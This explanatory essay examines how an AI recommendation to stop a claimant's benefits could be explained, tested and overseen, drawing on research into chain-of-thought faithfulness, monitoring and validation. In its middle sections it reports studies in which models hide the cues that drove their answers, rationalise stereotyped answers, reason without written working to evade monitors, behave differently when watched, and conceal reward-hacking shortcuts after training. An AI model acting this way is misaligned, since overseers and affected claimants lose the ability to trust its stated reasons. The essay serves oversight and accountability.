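The claimant's score only determined whether her file went to the language model. The official acted on the text the model returned, so the authority has to explain that text too. Suppose the text was: "Stop payment. An employer reported wages that the claimant did not declare (page 4), and she sent in three reports late (page 9)." Suppose also that the software had printed the score of 0.73 at the top of the file, but the recommendation does not mention it. Both stated reasons could be true, and the model might still have recommended stopping payment mainly because of the score.

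Feature attribution does little to explain a language model's output, because every word in the file is a separate input, and Krishna and colleagues found that attribution methods gave even more conflicting results for texts than for tables. The authority is more likely to offer an explanation in words, which the model itself can generate in any quantity.

### Asking the model why

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses all the text so far to calculate how likely each possible next token is. If the official asks the model why it recommended stopping payment, it repeats this procedure with his question added to the text. Its answer need not describe the calculation that produced the recommendation.

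In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum, and another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the standard method of carrying the one, which was not the method the network had used.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) gives further grounds for doubt. Models tend to agree with the user, and they produce coherent reasons even for wrong answers. Asking for reasons can also change the answer. If the authority adds "explain your decision" to its instructions after the appeal arrives, the explanation comes from a slightly different system than the one that handled her file.

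### Planting a cue

The chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer, is more likely to be faithful. The reasoning can help to produce the answer because the model calculates the answer from text that includes it. But the answer can also depend on parts of the file that the reasoning leaves out. Some suppliers show customers only a summary of the chain of thought, so the authority does not have the text itself.

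Researchers usually test faithfulness by asking a model the same question with and without a cue, such as "I think the answer is C". If the model switches to C, the cue probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it:

mention rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the cue / all answers that switched to the cue.

Suppose 200 answers switch and the reasoning mentions the cue in 60 of them, a rate of 30%. If 20 of the 200 would have switched by chance, the cue caused only 180 switches, and the rate is closer to 33%.

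Miles Turpin and colleagues published the best-known early version in 2023. In one experiment they put worked examples before each question and reordered the options so that the right answer in the examples was always (A). GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose (A) for the new question. Across 13 tasks, cues lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The team read 426 explanations that supported a cued answer, and only one mentioned the cue. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts that the models wrote detailed justifications of the wrong answers. The team also used questions about social groups, and according to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026), the explanations often rationalised stereotyped answers without mentioning the stereotyped characteristic. This result is more worrying for a benefits authority, because such an explanation would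 hide discrimination.

Anthropic repeated the test in 2025 with six kinds of hint on reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. When a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek's R1. The unfaithful chains of thought, which left out the hint, were longer on average than the faithful ones, so a court should not take length as a sign of faithfulness.

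These rates depend on how researchers count. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) separates reasoning that merely mentions a hint from reasoning that uses it as a reason. Reasoning that mentions the user's suggestion but justifies the same answer on other grounds would pass a simple count of mentions, though it may misstate why the model gave that answer. Single runs are also unreliable because a model can answer the same question differently each time. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), which credits its hints to a professor, a friend or a dog, therefore runs two of its three models 500 times on each question under each condition.

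A developer might object that real files don't contain planted cues. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) tested models for contradictions without planting any, using paired questions such as whether Lota in Chile has a larger area than Buffalo in New York and, separately, whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. A model that answers yes to both, with a plausible argument each time, has probably not based both answers on those arguments. The rate of such rationalisation ranged from 13% for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. The same Claude model left most hints unmentioned in Anthropic's test. The two results are compatible, because the paired questions detect only influences strong enough to make a model contradict itself. In the claimant's case, the score at the top of the file is much like a planted cue, so Anthropic's figure is more relevant.

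### When the model does not need to write its reasoning down

A chain of thought is more dependable when the model cannot reach the answer without it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) compares cues that state a planted answer with cues that contain a calculation yielding it. A model that cannot do the calculation internally has to write out the steps, where a reader can see them. The paper repeats an earlier experiment on eleven models and reports that the effect holds across them. It uses only questions that each model can answer unaided, because a model that doesn't know the answer has an ordinary reason to follow a cue. This restriction roughly halved how often one model followed the cues that required calculation.

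Unfortunately, the recommendation about the claimant is closer to the easy kind of task, because a model given "0.73, above threshold" can recommend stopping payment without writing down any calculation.

Newer models can also do more without written working. In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on tests it runs before companies release their models. Its main concern is whether a monitor that reads the actions or reasoning of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, would notice misconduct. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties such monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take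 a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for models tested earlier. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggled to keep this up over very long texts. The institute did not measure how often this happens in ordinary use, and it still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct takes long reasoning.

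OpenAI's position became less optimistic during 2026. In March it published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which treated models' difficulty in controlling their written reasoning as grounds for some confidence in it. By November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. It relied on two indirect measures, how much a model can do without written reasoning and how well it can control what it writes, and called both imperfect.

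Training can also make the reasoning less informative. Google gave an example when it released Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026. In a small training run, separate from any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts (getting a high mark without doing the task properly) had also affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grading no longer covered the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty made the model mention its shortcuts less often.

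An authority could ask its supplier whether training ever rewarded or penalised the reasoning text, but a supplier may not notice this when it happens. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic accidentally did this in about 8% of the training episodes for its model Claude Mythos Preview.

Developers can also train a model to acknowledge what influenced its answer. *CRoS* (2026) gives examples in which a planted hint leads models to switch from a right answer to a wrong one. The model trained with its method acknowledges the hint, while the others do not. It is unclear how well this training works for influences that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites a training method that gained 35 percentage points on planted hints but only two on more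 general questions. A supplier's good result on planted hints is therefore weak evidence that its model will acknowledge what influenced its answer on a benefits file.

### Citations to the file

The recommendation cites pages 4 and 9, which anyone with the file can check. This is an advantage over a reason given without citations. If page 4 shows someone else's wages, the claimant can find the error without knowing anything about language models.

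A correct citation may still be unfaithful. The model might base its recommendation on the score and then cite pages that support the recommendation. Jonas Wallat and colleagues tested for this in 2024 and found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful, even though the cited documents could well support the statements.

Researchers who study text classifiers have two measures that carry over to citations. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) applies them to legal documents by masking the words that an explanation presents as important. Let *p* be the share of runs in which the model recommends stopping payment. Then

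comprehensiveness = p(whole file) − p(file without the cited passages),

sufficiency = p(whole file) − p(cited passages alone).

If the cited passages really drove the recommendation, the first number should be large and the second close to zero.

Passages that pass such tests may not be the ones a lawyer would choose. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) examined passages that programs had extracted to explain predicted outcomes in human rights cases, and legal experts disagreed with the selections. The extraction may be wrong, or it may correctly show that the classifier relies on passages no lawyer would consider relevant. The paper also tested whether language models could judge the passages in place of the experts. Some agreed with one expert to a fair degree, but the sample had only 30 documents and the models often disagreed with one another about the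 same document. An authority therefore shouldn't use a second language model as its only check on the first.

### Arguments that can be attacked point by point

*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* argues for a different form of explanation, a set of arguments with a record of which arguments attack which others. It points out that legal conclusions are defeasible, meaning they hold until someone shows an exception. For example, a program can represent a precedent as one rule favouring the claimant, one favouring the authority, and a third that settles which prevails.

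The usual mathematical basis is a framework that Phan Minh Dung published in 1995. A program accepts every argument that nobody has attacked, rejects every argument that an accepted one attacks, sets the rejected ones aside and repeats. In the claimant's case the arguments might be:

| Argument | What it attacks |
|---|---|
| A: She had undeclared wages, so payment should stop | |
| B: The wages belong to another woman of the same name | A |
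| C: The wage record carries the claimant's tax number | B |
| D: A clerk at the authority added that number by hand | C |

No argument attacks D, so the program accepts D and rejects C. B then has no accepted attacker, so the program accepts B and rejects A. If the authority then produces the employer's original return with her tax number on it, this new argument defeats D. The program now accepts C and rejects B, and the recommendation stands. The claimant can see which point she has to answer, and she could not learn this from a list of SHAP values.

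Whether the structure is faithful depends on whether it is produced before or after the outcome. If the language model recommends stopping payment and then draws up the arguments, those arguments are another account written afterwards. If the model only extracts arguments from the file, and a short program calculates the outcome from them, anyone can trace how the program reached that outcome. The extraction remains opaque, and the model might overlook a letter from a hospital, but the claimant can add the missing argument herself and have the program recalculate the outcome. The paper lists testing in real judicial settings among the open challenges, so the case for this approach is still mostly theoretical.

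### Tracing the calculation inside the model

All these explanations consist of text or depend on the model's outputs. Researchers can also examine activations, the numbers a network's units produce while it processes a text. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method that turns activations into an attribution graph, a diagram of the intermediate steps between a prompt and an output.

The researchers first train a substitute network that imitates parts of the original using features, which are components that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept. They run the prompt, record which features are active, and calculate how much each one adds to later features and to the output. They then delete the weak links from the resulting graph and group related features by hand. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from "Dallas" to features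 for Texas and then to "Austin".

Such a graph is a hypothesis, because the substitute network may work differently from the original. The researchers test it by intervening in the original model. When they replaced the activations for Texas with those for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is evidence that the Texas features contributed to the original answer.

One graph directly showed that a chain of thought was unfaithful. The prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes how the model worked backwards from the hint and produced an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. The model's written reasoning looked like an ordinary calculation.

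The method was far from routine when Anthropic published it. The researchers said it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that understanding one prompt took a few hours even when it had only tens of words. The substitute network gave the same output as the original in about half of cases. The first version also did not explain the model's attention, so it could not show why the model drew on one passage and ignored another. These limits matter in legal decisions because a claimant's file may have thousands of words, and her lawyer wants to know why the model relied on one line at the top. Later work has begun to trace attention too.

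Newer tools are meant to save labour by describing activations in ordinary language. Karvonen and colleagues tested three of them, including one that answers questions about activations and one that describes them freely. They gave an AI agent a transcript of a model's behaviour and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would alter that behaviour. The agent predicted no better with any of the tools than with the transcript alone. The tools usually identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but when the first caused the second, one of the tools explicitly said so in only 0.6% of cases. The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier experiments on models trained to hide something. They may therefore be useful for finding leads, which someone then has to test.

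It is unclear whether any court has received an attribution graph as evidence. A party that offers one should at least report the interventions it tried, including those that failed, and how many prompts it tried to trace before one worked. Otherwise, a judge cannot tell whether the result is typical.

### A true reason that does not help the claimant

An explanation that is true and faithful may still mislead the claimant about whether to appeal. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, November 2026) examined what happens when several rules each justify a refusal. In one example, American rules bar a family from public housing because its assets exceed $100,000, and separately because it owns a suitable home. A language model's explanation to the family mentioned only the assets. If the family reduces its assets and applies again, the home will still disqualify it.

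The study used seven rule systems, three for American benefits (food assistance, public housing and student aid) and four for access to computer systems. The rules are exact, so a program can calculate every sufficient reason for a refusal and check whether any change to the facts an explanation cites could reverse the outcome. An explanation passes only if it cites at least one fact from every independent reason. Arunkumar had 20 language models explain up to 420 refusals and scored 141,750 explanations.

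When a refusal had several reasons, citing only one correct reason almost never helped in six of the seven systems. Of the explanations that covered one reason completely, 37% left the person unable to reverse the refusal by changing the facts cited. On refusals with several reasons, the best commercial models passed 92% to 99% of the time, while small open models passed 23% to 70% of the time. With four or more independent reasons, the commercial models' average pass rate was 84%.

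Three language models used as judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a high mark for the correctness of their stated reasons, but those marks hardly distinguished useful explanations from useless ones. The strongest judge distinguished them very well when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Instructing a model to name every rule behind the refusal raised pass rates by 14 to 61 percentage points among the 14 open models with the most room to improve.

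Even these figures overstate the quality of the explanations, because an explanation passes if any change to the cited facts would work, including one the explanation didn't propose. Arunkumar had 13 models address the applicant and then applied the changes they proposed, which worked in 8% to 56% of cases. The refusals were synthetic combinations of facts, so none of these rates describes real applicants.

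Reapplying with new facts differs from appealing, but the same logic applies to both. If the claimant proves that the wages belong to someone else, the authority may answer that her late reports are enough to justify stopping payment. Before she decides, she should ask whether the authority relies on any other ground that would be enough by itself, because she would have to defeat that one too. In the three benefit systems, between 45% and 86% of refusals with several reasons rested on facts that an applicant cannot reasonably change, such as citizenship. An applicant refused on such a fact should focus on showing that the authority has the fact or the rule wrong.

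The authority should not leave this list of grounds to the language model. The strongest open model passed 97% of the time when given the rules and 58% without them. Where the rules are exact, a program can calculate the full list and the language model can put it into plain words.

### Testing the recommendation to stop payment

An expert for the claimant would begin with the two cited pages, checking whether the wages on page 4 are hers and fall within the period of the claim, and whether page 9 shows three late reports. The expert would also check whether the file contains an excuse that the summary left out. These checks require no access to the model and may settle the appeal.

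If she has access, she can treat each stated reason as a prediction and test it. If the wages drove the recommendation, the model should make it less often when they are removed. Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of test. In one of their examples, a model misdescribed a piece of computer code in 26 of 30 runs, but in only one of 30 after they renamed two of the code's parameters. A full investigation, with five to 15 such experiments, cost about $1 to $2, so the authority could hardly refuse one because of the cost.

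Suppose the expert runs the same version of the model 30 times on each version of the file, with these invented results:

| Version of the file | Runs that recommend stopping payment |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 27 of 30 |
| Without the wages | 24 of 30 |
| Without the late reports | 26 of 30 |
| Without the wages and the late reports | 22 of 30 |
| Only pages 4 and 9 | 5 of 30 |
| Without the score | 6 of 30 |

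The comprehensiveness of the two citations is 0.90 − 0.73 = 0.17, and their sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.17 = 0.73. Both figures are poor. The recommendation depends mainly on the score, which it does not mention. The expert should remove the stated reasons together as well as one at a time, because either alone might be enough to keep the recommendation in place.

She can also estimate how likely it is that the score made the difference. With the score, the model recommends stopping payment in 27 of 30 runs. At most six of those 27 would have had the same result without it, so the score was decisive in at least 21 of them, or 78%. This is above the civil standard of more likely than not, but 30 runs are too few to rely on, because taking the unfavourable ends of the 95% confidence intervals lowers the figure to just under half. With the same proportions in 300 runs, the same calculation would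 give about 70%.

The other side will challenge the edits, since deleting the score may leave a phrase like "above threshold" elsewhere in the file, and *From Plausible to Actionable* warns that changes unrelated to the decision can also affect a model's answers. The expert should therefore also test the file with a low score instead of no score, and make irrelevant edits of similar length to see how much the results vary when nothing relevant has changed. She should also use the authority's own instructions and file format. According to 凤凰网, AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether anyone is monitoring them, and an obviously artificial file might have a similar effect.

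She could then testify about which model version and settings she used, what she changed, and how often each version of the file led to a recommendation to stop payment. With enough runs, she could add that the score more probably than not made the difference. She could not testify that the chain of thought records the model's real reasons, or that the model "believed" the claimant had hidden income. The same limits apply to a witness for the authority. He may produce the recommendation and any reasoning text as a record of what the model wrote, but he has no basis for swearing that payment stopped because of the wages on page 4. Only the official, who never saw page 4, can give evidence about why he agreed with the recommendation.

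## Measuring the errors of the model and of the people who use it

The claimant's expert can show what the recommendation depended on, but the tribunal may care more about how often such recommendations are wrong. A validation study can measure this by running the model on cases with known answers and counting its mistakes, even if nobody can explain the model. Courts already accept similar evidence about drug-detection dogs. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a dog's good results in controlled tests can be reason enough to trust its alert, and it did not require anyone to explain how the dog recognised the smell.

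### Designing a validation study

Measuring a model's errors requires cases whose correct answers are known, and these are usually the hardest part to obtain. A benefits authority, for example, knows whether it overpaid someone only if an investigator checked, and investigators mostly check people whom the model flagged. Its records therefore contain few of the overpayments that the model missed. To find those, the authority has to select claims at random, regardless of their scores, and investigate every claim selected.

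Past decisions are a poor substitute for answers known to be correct, because officials make mistakes too. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 Los Angeles debt cases in which the court had given default judgment, meaning judgment against someone who did not respond to the claim. In 4% of the cases, a defect should have prevented judgment. In another 10%, the court should have awarded a smaller sum, and in 32% the claim needed to be corrected before judgment. A model that copied the court perfectly would have repeated these errors.

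The team therefore made its own answer key. Three law students assessed each case separately under written guidelines, and the team used the majority view as the answer. Before the vote, the students' agreement on the five requirements that some cases failed ranged from 88% to 97%. A study cannot reliably measure an error rate much lower than that of its answer key.

The team used 20 cases to develop its system, an assistant built on a language model, and tested it on the other 168. A model will look better than it is if developers test it on cases they have already used to adjust it. The benefits authority could avoid this by testing on claims that arrived after training ended. People who gain from a good result should not choose the cases or mark the answers.

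The test cases should also resemble the disputed one. A language model that summarises typed forms well may misread a scanned letter from a hospital, and a score that works in one region may fail in another. One of the Wisconsin warnings about COMPAS was that nobody had validated the tool for that state. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) tests a different court risk score in one South Dakota county and gives results by race and gender.

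A model can be accurate overall and still do badly for one group, so testers should report errors separately for every group large enough to measure. Worledge and colleagues also ran 155 cases eight times each, changing only the defendant's name to suggest a different race or gender. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between groups. The authority could easily run this test on its language model, but it would detect only a reaction to names. Other details, such as an address, can reveal as much as a name, and the authority needs each group's real error rates to find bias that comes from them.

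Scores also need to be calibrated, meaning that they match the observed frequency of overpayment. If they are calibrated, the authority has overpaid about 73% of the claimants who score about 0.73. If it has overpaid only 40% of them, the model may still rank claimants usefully, but an official who reads 0.73 as a probability will overestimate the risk.

These results apply only to one version of a system with one set of settings. If the supplier updates the language model or the authority changes its threshold, the error rates may change, so the authority needs to test again. It should reserve some cases for retesting.

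### What a test result proves

Suppose the testers run 300 randomly chosen cases and find no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of such a clean result would be

(1 − p)³⁰⁰.

If a model's true error rate is 1%, a test of 300 cases has about a 4.9% chance of finding no errors. Testers who find none in 300 cases can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%. When a test finds no errors, the upper limit at this confidence level is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so a claim of "less than one error in 1,000" needs about 3,000 cases without an error. If the test includes only 30 people from some group and finds no errors among them, the model's error rate for that group could still be almost 10%.

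The chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent also depends on how common fraud is. Suppose 2% of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and a model flags 90% of these and 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Not fraudulent | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flags, or 27%, are correct. The authority could truthfully tell a tribunal that its model catches 90% of fraud and clears 95% of honest claimants. The tribunal might then wrongly conclude that a flagged claimant is probably a fraudster. Overall accuracy is no better guide. This model classifies 94.9% of claims correctly, but a model that never flagged anyone would classify 98% correctly.

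The mix of test cases matters for the same reason. If the testers had used equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims, about 95% of the same model's flags would have been right. A tribunal that hears such a figure should ask how common fraud was in the test.

This calculation can be easier with odds. The model flags 90% of fraudulent claims and 5% of honest ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of fraud by 18, which is called the likelihood ratio. The odds rise from 2 to 98 to 36 to 98, which is again a probability of 27%.

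### Tests of DNA software

Probabilistic genotyping, the newer software for DNA mixtures, also reports a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the DNA evidence is if the suspect contributed to the mixture with how probable it is if a stranger did instead. To validate the software, a laboratory mixes DNA from known people in known proportions. It then uses the software to compare the mixture with the DNA of people who contributed and of people who did not.

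The ratios should mostly be high for contributors and low for everyone else. If the software is calibrated, non-contributors should get a ratio of 1,000 or more at most once in 1,000 comparisons. Testers can check this by counting, but when a prosecutor quotes a ratio in the billions, testers would need billions of comparisons to check it the same way.

In their 2016 report, the US president's science advisers accepted the evidence for these programs only for certain DNA mixtures, such as those from three people in which the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA. They noted that the developers had carried out most of the studies, and they wanted independent groups to do more. In 2018 the developers of STRmix, a leading program, responded with pooled results from 31 laboratories, covering 2,825 mixtures of three to six people. This is far more evidence, but laboratories that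 have adopted a program are not entirely independent testers of it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) then reviewed methods for interpreting DNA mixtures. According to ISHI News' *NIST Publishes Review of DNA Mixture Interpretation Methods*, NIST identified many peer-reviewed studies in its 2021 draft but found too little public data for outsiders to assess the methods' reliability. NIST considered 63 sets of comments and several newer studies before publishing the final version in December 2024. Its *DNA Mixture Interpretation* page now offers a supplement that summarises the public validation data.

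Published averages are of limited use to a defence expert. If five people have handled a knife, even a flawless study of two-person DNA mixtures is little help in assessing the sample from its handle. She needs the individual test results to look for mixtures with as many contributors and as little DNA as hers. These results may help her more than the program's code, which parties have also fought over.

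### Tests of face recognition

Error rates in face recognition vary greatly with the conditions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports a rate of about one in 1,000 when people cooperate and the lighting is controlled. The rate is much higher for surveillance images, and harder to measure. By March 2026, at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States had been linked to false matches. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after software matched him to a grainy picture of a hooded, partly hidden face. Even if an error rate of one in 1,000 were correct for passport photographs, it would not have shown how reliable that match was.

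Police often compare one picture with a whole database, and a longer list of faces gives more chances of a false match. In British tests reported by Computer Weekly, software from the Japanese company NEC falsely matched one person in 60,000 against a list of 1,000 faces, and about one in 6,000 against a list of 10,000.

The error rates of facial recognition also depend on the threshold for a match. Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that police use to search more than 19 million custody photographs. The journalist Tom Quinn gives its false positive rates as 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs raised the threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches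 that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change the following month. The Home Office and the police chiefs would not tell the reporters which threshold was in use, although a defendant identified by this system would need to know it to assess the error rates.

He would also need the version number. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* explains that the police were using a 2020 version that the supplier had since updated several times. Good results for a newer version would not have applied to it. The Home Office has bought a replacement from another supplier. The Home Office's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Idemia facial recognition algorithm* (2025) reports that independent tests found settings at which the replacement is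 highly accurate and its performance does not vary significantly between demographic groups.

### An average error rate and one claimant

An error rate is measured over many cases, and the claimant may object that it is weak evidence about hers. In a well-known example from 1977, the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with a thousand spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. Any one spectator is slightly more likely than not to have got in without paying, yet few people think that a court should hold him liable on that basis. The authority would make a similar argument if it said that people with scores like the claimant's have usually been overpaid.

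It could reply that all evidence depends on generalisations. A court trusts an eyewitness partly because people who stand close by in good light usually recognise a face correctly. The claimant's score also depends on her own income and reports, while the rodeo figures contain nothing about the individual spectator. Testers can make the comparison more specific by looking only at claimants with similar mismatches, or at those who reported late because of illness. But each restriction leaves fewer cases, and finding no errors in 30 cases is only weak evidence that errors are rare.

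I find the objection more convincing when the authority uses a low error rate to prove its case than when the claimant cites a high one in her defence.

If 73% of a model's fraud flags are wrong, a flag alone cannot prove fraud, and a person who has been flagged can point this out without knowing why the model flagged her. If only 5% are wrong, her flag may still be one of them, but she cannot show this from the error rate. The authority should therefore produce evidence about her own case, such as wage records.

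A tribunal can combine the two kinds of evidence using likelihood ratios. Suppose that, among flagged claimants, a confirmed hospital stay is three times as common in honest cases as in fraudulent ones. In the fraud example, such a stay would divide the odds of fraud by three, from 36:98 to 12:98, a probability of about 11%.

### Article 14 and automation bias

The authority may answer that its official was there to catch the model's errors. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. If a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must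 normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although legislation can exempt the police. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both articles are among the postponed provisions.

Article 14 does not specify how many errors the overseer has to catch. An official may know about automation bias from a course and still agree with every recommendation. The official may also be unable to do better than the model. The Federation of American Scientists points out that face recognition is often more accurate than people and tends to fail on difficult images, where people may be unable to correct it.

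### Judges with and without a risk score

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, measured what judges do with a risk score. The score came from the Public Safety Assessment, which uses criminal history and age to rate the risk that an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new crime. A second formula turns the ratings into a recommendation for release or cash bail. Both steps are simple enough to follow, so the tool is not opaque. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes how court employees numbered cases in order of arrival and gave the judge the score only in even-numbered cases.

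The trial could measure how the score changed the judge's errors but not their total, because nobody can observe what people held on bail would have done if released. The two groups were alike on average, so about the same share of each would have offended if the judge had released everyone. If the judge released fewer future offenders in the group with scores, he must have set bail for correspondingly more of them.

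*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) applied this reasoning to 1,891 cases and found no significant improvement in accuracy. The judge did not reliably override the recommendation in the right cases. But automatically following either that recommendation or one from Llama 3, a 2024 language model, would have been worse because it would have imposed more unnecessary bail.

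*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results. The score moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations. For instance, among people with the second-highest score for new crime, the share released without cash bail fell from 58% to 45%. Yet 28% of people in the group with scores had new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the group without them. The researchers' best guess is that the score distinguished poorly between high and low risks, and that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of people.

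The trial also shows why an override rate alone can mislead as a measure of independent judgment. The judge's decisions differed from the recommendation in 24.5% of the cases where he saw it and in 30.1% of the cases where he did not. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a later trial of the same score in Utah, where judges often set cash bail when the recommendation was release.

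| Trial | Decisions that differed from an unseen recommendation | Decisions that differed from a recommendation the judge saw | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | 30.1% | 24.5% | 5.6 points |
| Utah | 57.7% | 51.7% | 6.0 points |

Judges in Utah departed from the recommendation twice as often, but seeing it increased their agreement by about the same amount. Without the first column, an observer might have thought the score had much less influence there. The design of a trial can also affect how strongly judges seem to respond. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) explores this problem through simulations based on the Dane County data.

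*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, finds little evidence that judges rely too much on risk scores. In one study it cites, the influence of the recommendations declined over time. In another study, of 62 judges, a minority did better than the algorithm when they overrode it. These judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult. The less successful judges more often jailed people with out-of-state addresses, which predict misconduct poorly.

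Advice can also help people who don't follow it mechanically. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which child protection workers could see an algorithm's predictions when deciding which reports to investigate. Hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21%. Notes from the workers' discussions suggest that the algorithm drew their attention to other relevant information.

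None of this is very reassuring about the claimant's official, because the judges could read a file and form their own view of it, while he read only a summary written by the system he was supposed to check.

### Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

Explanations could improve oversight by exposing bad reasoning, but they could also weaken it by making bad advice more persuasive. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment, unrelated to law, in which explanations made participants more willing to accept advice but no better at spotting errors. The share who followed correct advice rose from 69.9% to 74.6% with explanations. The share who rejected wrong advice was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be chance.

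*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested charts that showed 48 participants how an AI system for parole decisions was biased. Their decisions became significantly fairer, but their automation bias did not fall significantly. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate reduction.

Results from medicine are more encouraging. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a study in which highlighting the relevant parts of a scan reduced automation bias among junior radiologists from 41.7% to 20.0%. The highlighting may have helped because a radiologist can compare the highlighted area with the scan itself.

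The assistant that Worledge and colleagues built for debt cases also lets users check its answers by citing passages from the court file and highlighting them in the original documents. In their trial, 66 law students reviewed cases with or without it. The students who had it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements and took about a quarter less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but accepted a few that unaided students would have caught. The trial did not include a version without citations, so it cannot show how much the citations contributed. The students also had up to ten minutes per case, while the court's staff have about four.

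### Figures that would show real oversight

*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) judges whether human oversight is nominal by how often reviewers reject the algorithm's recommendations. This is a sensible place to start, although a high rejection rate is harder to interpret than a low one. If tests show that 73% of flags are wrong and officials reject only 2% of them, the oversight is not working.

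Suppose officials judge the 670 flags in the fraud example as accurately as participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* judged advice without explanations. They would reject 196 of the 490 wrong flags, but also 54 of the 180 correct ones. That is an override rate of 37%, but only 126 of the 420 people whose payments they still stop, or 30%, would have committed fraud. If the officials rejected the same number of flags at random, that share would be 27%. If they judged the flags as accurately as participants who saw explanations, it would be about 31%.

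The authority therefore needs to know which recommendations its officials reject. It can find out by adding invented files with known answers to their ordinary work. If officials reject 48 of 60 wrong recommendations and only six of 60 sound ones, they are clearly telling the two apart, although the true rate at which they reject wrong recommendations could be from about 68% to 88%. The authority should also hide the recommendation in a random sample of real files, as the Dane County trial did, to see what officials decide without it.

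| Figure | Suggests real oversight | Suggests a formality |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations rejected | Close to the share that tests show to be wrong | Almost none, although many are wrong |
| Rejections of invented files | Most wrong recommendations and few sound ones | Wrong and sound recommendations at similar rates |
| Decisions with the recommendation hidden | Similar quality, with some different results | Officials cannot decide without it |
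| Time spent and pages opened | Long enough to read the cited pages, which officials opened | A few seconds, with the cited pages unopened |

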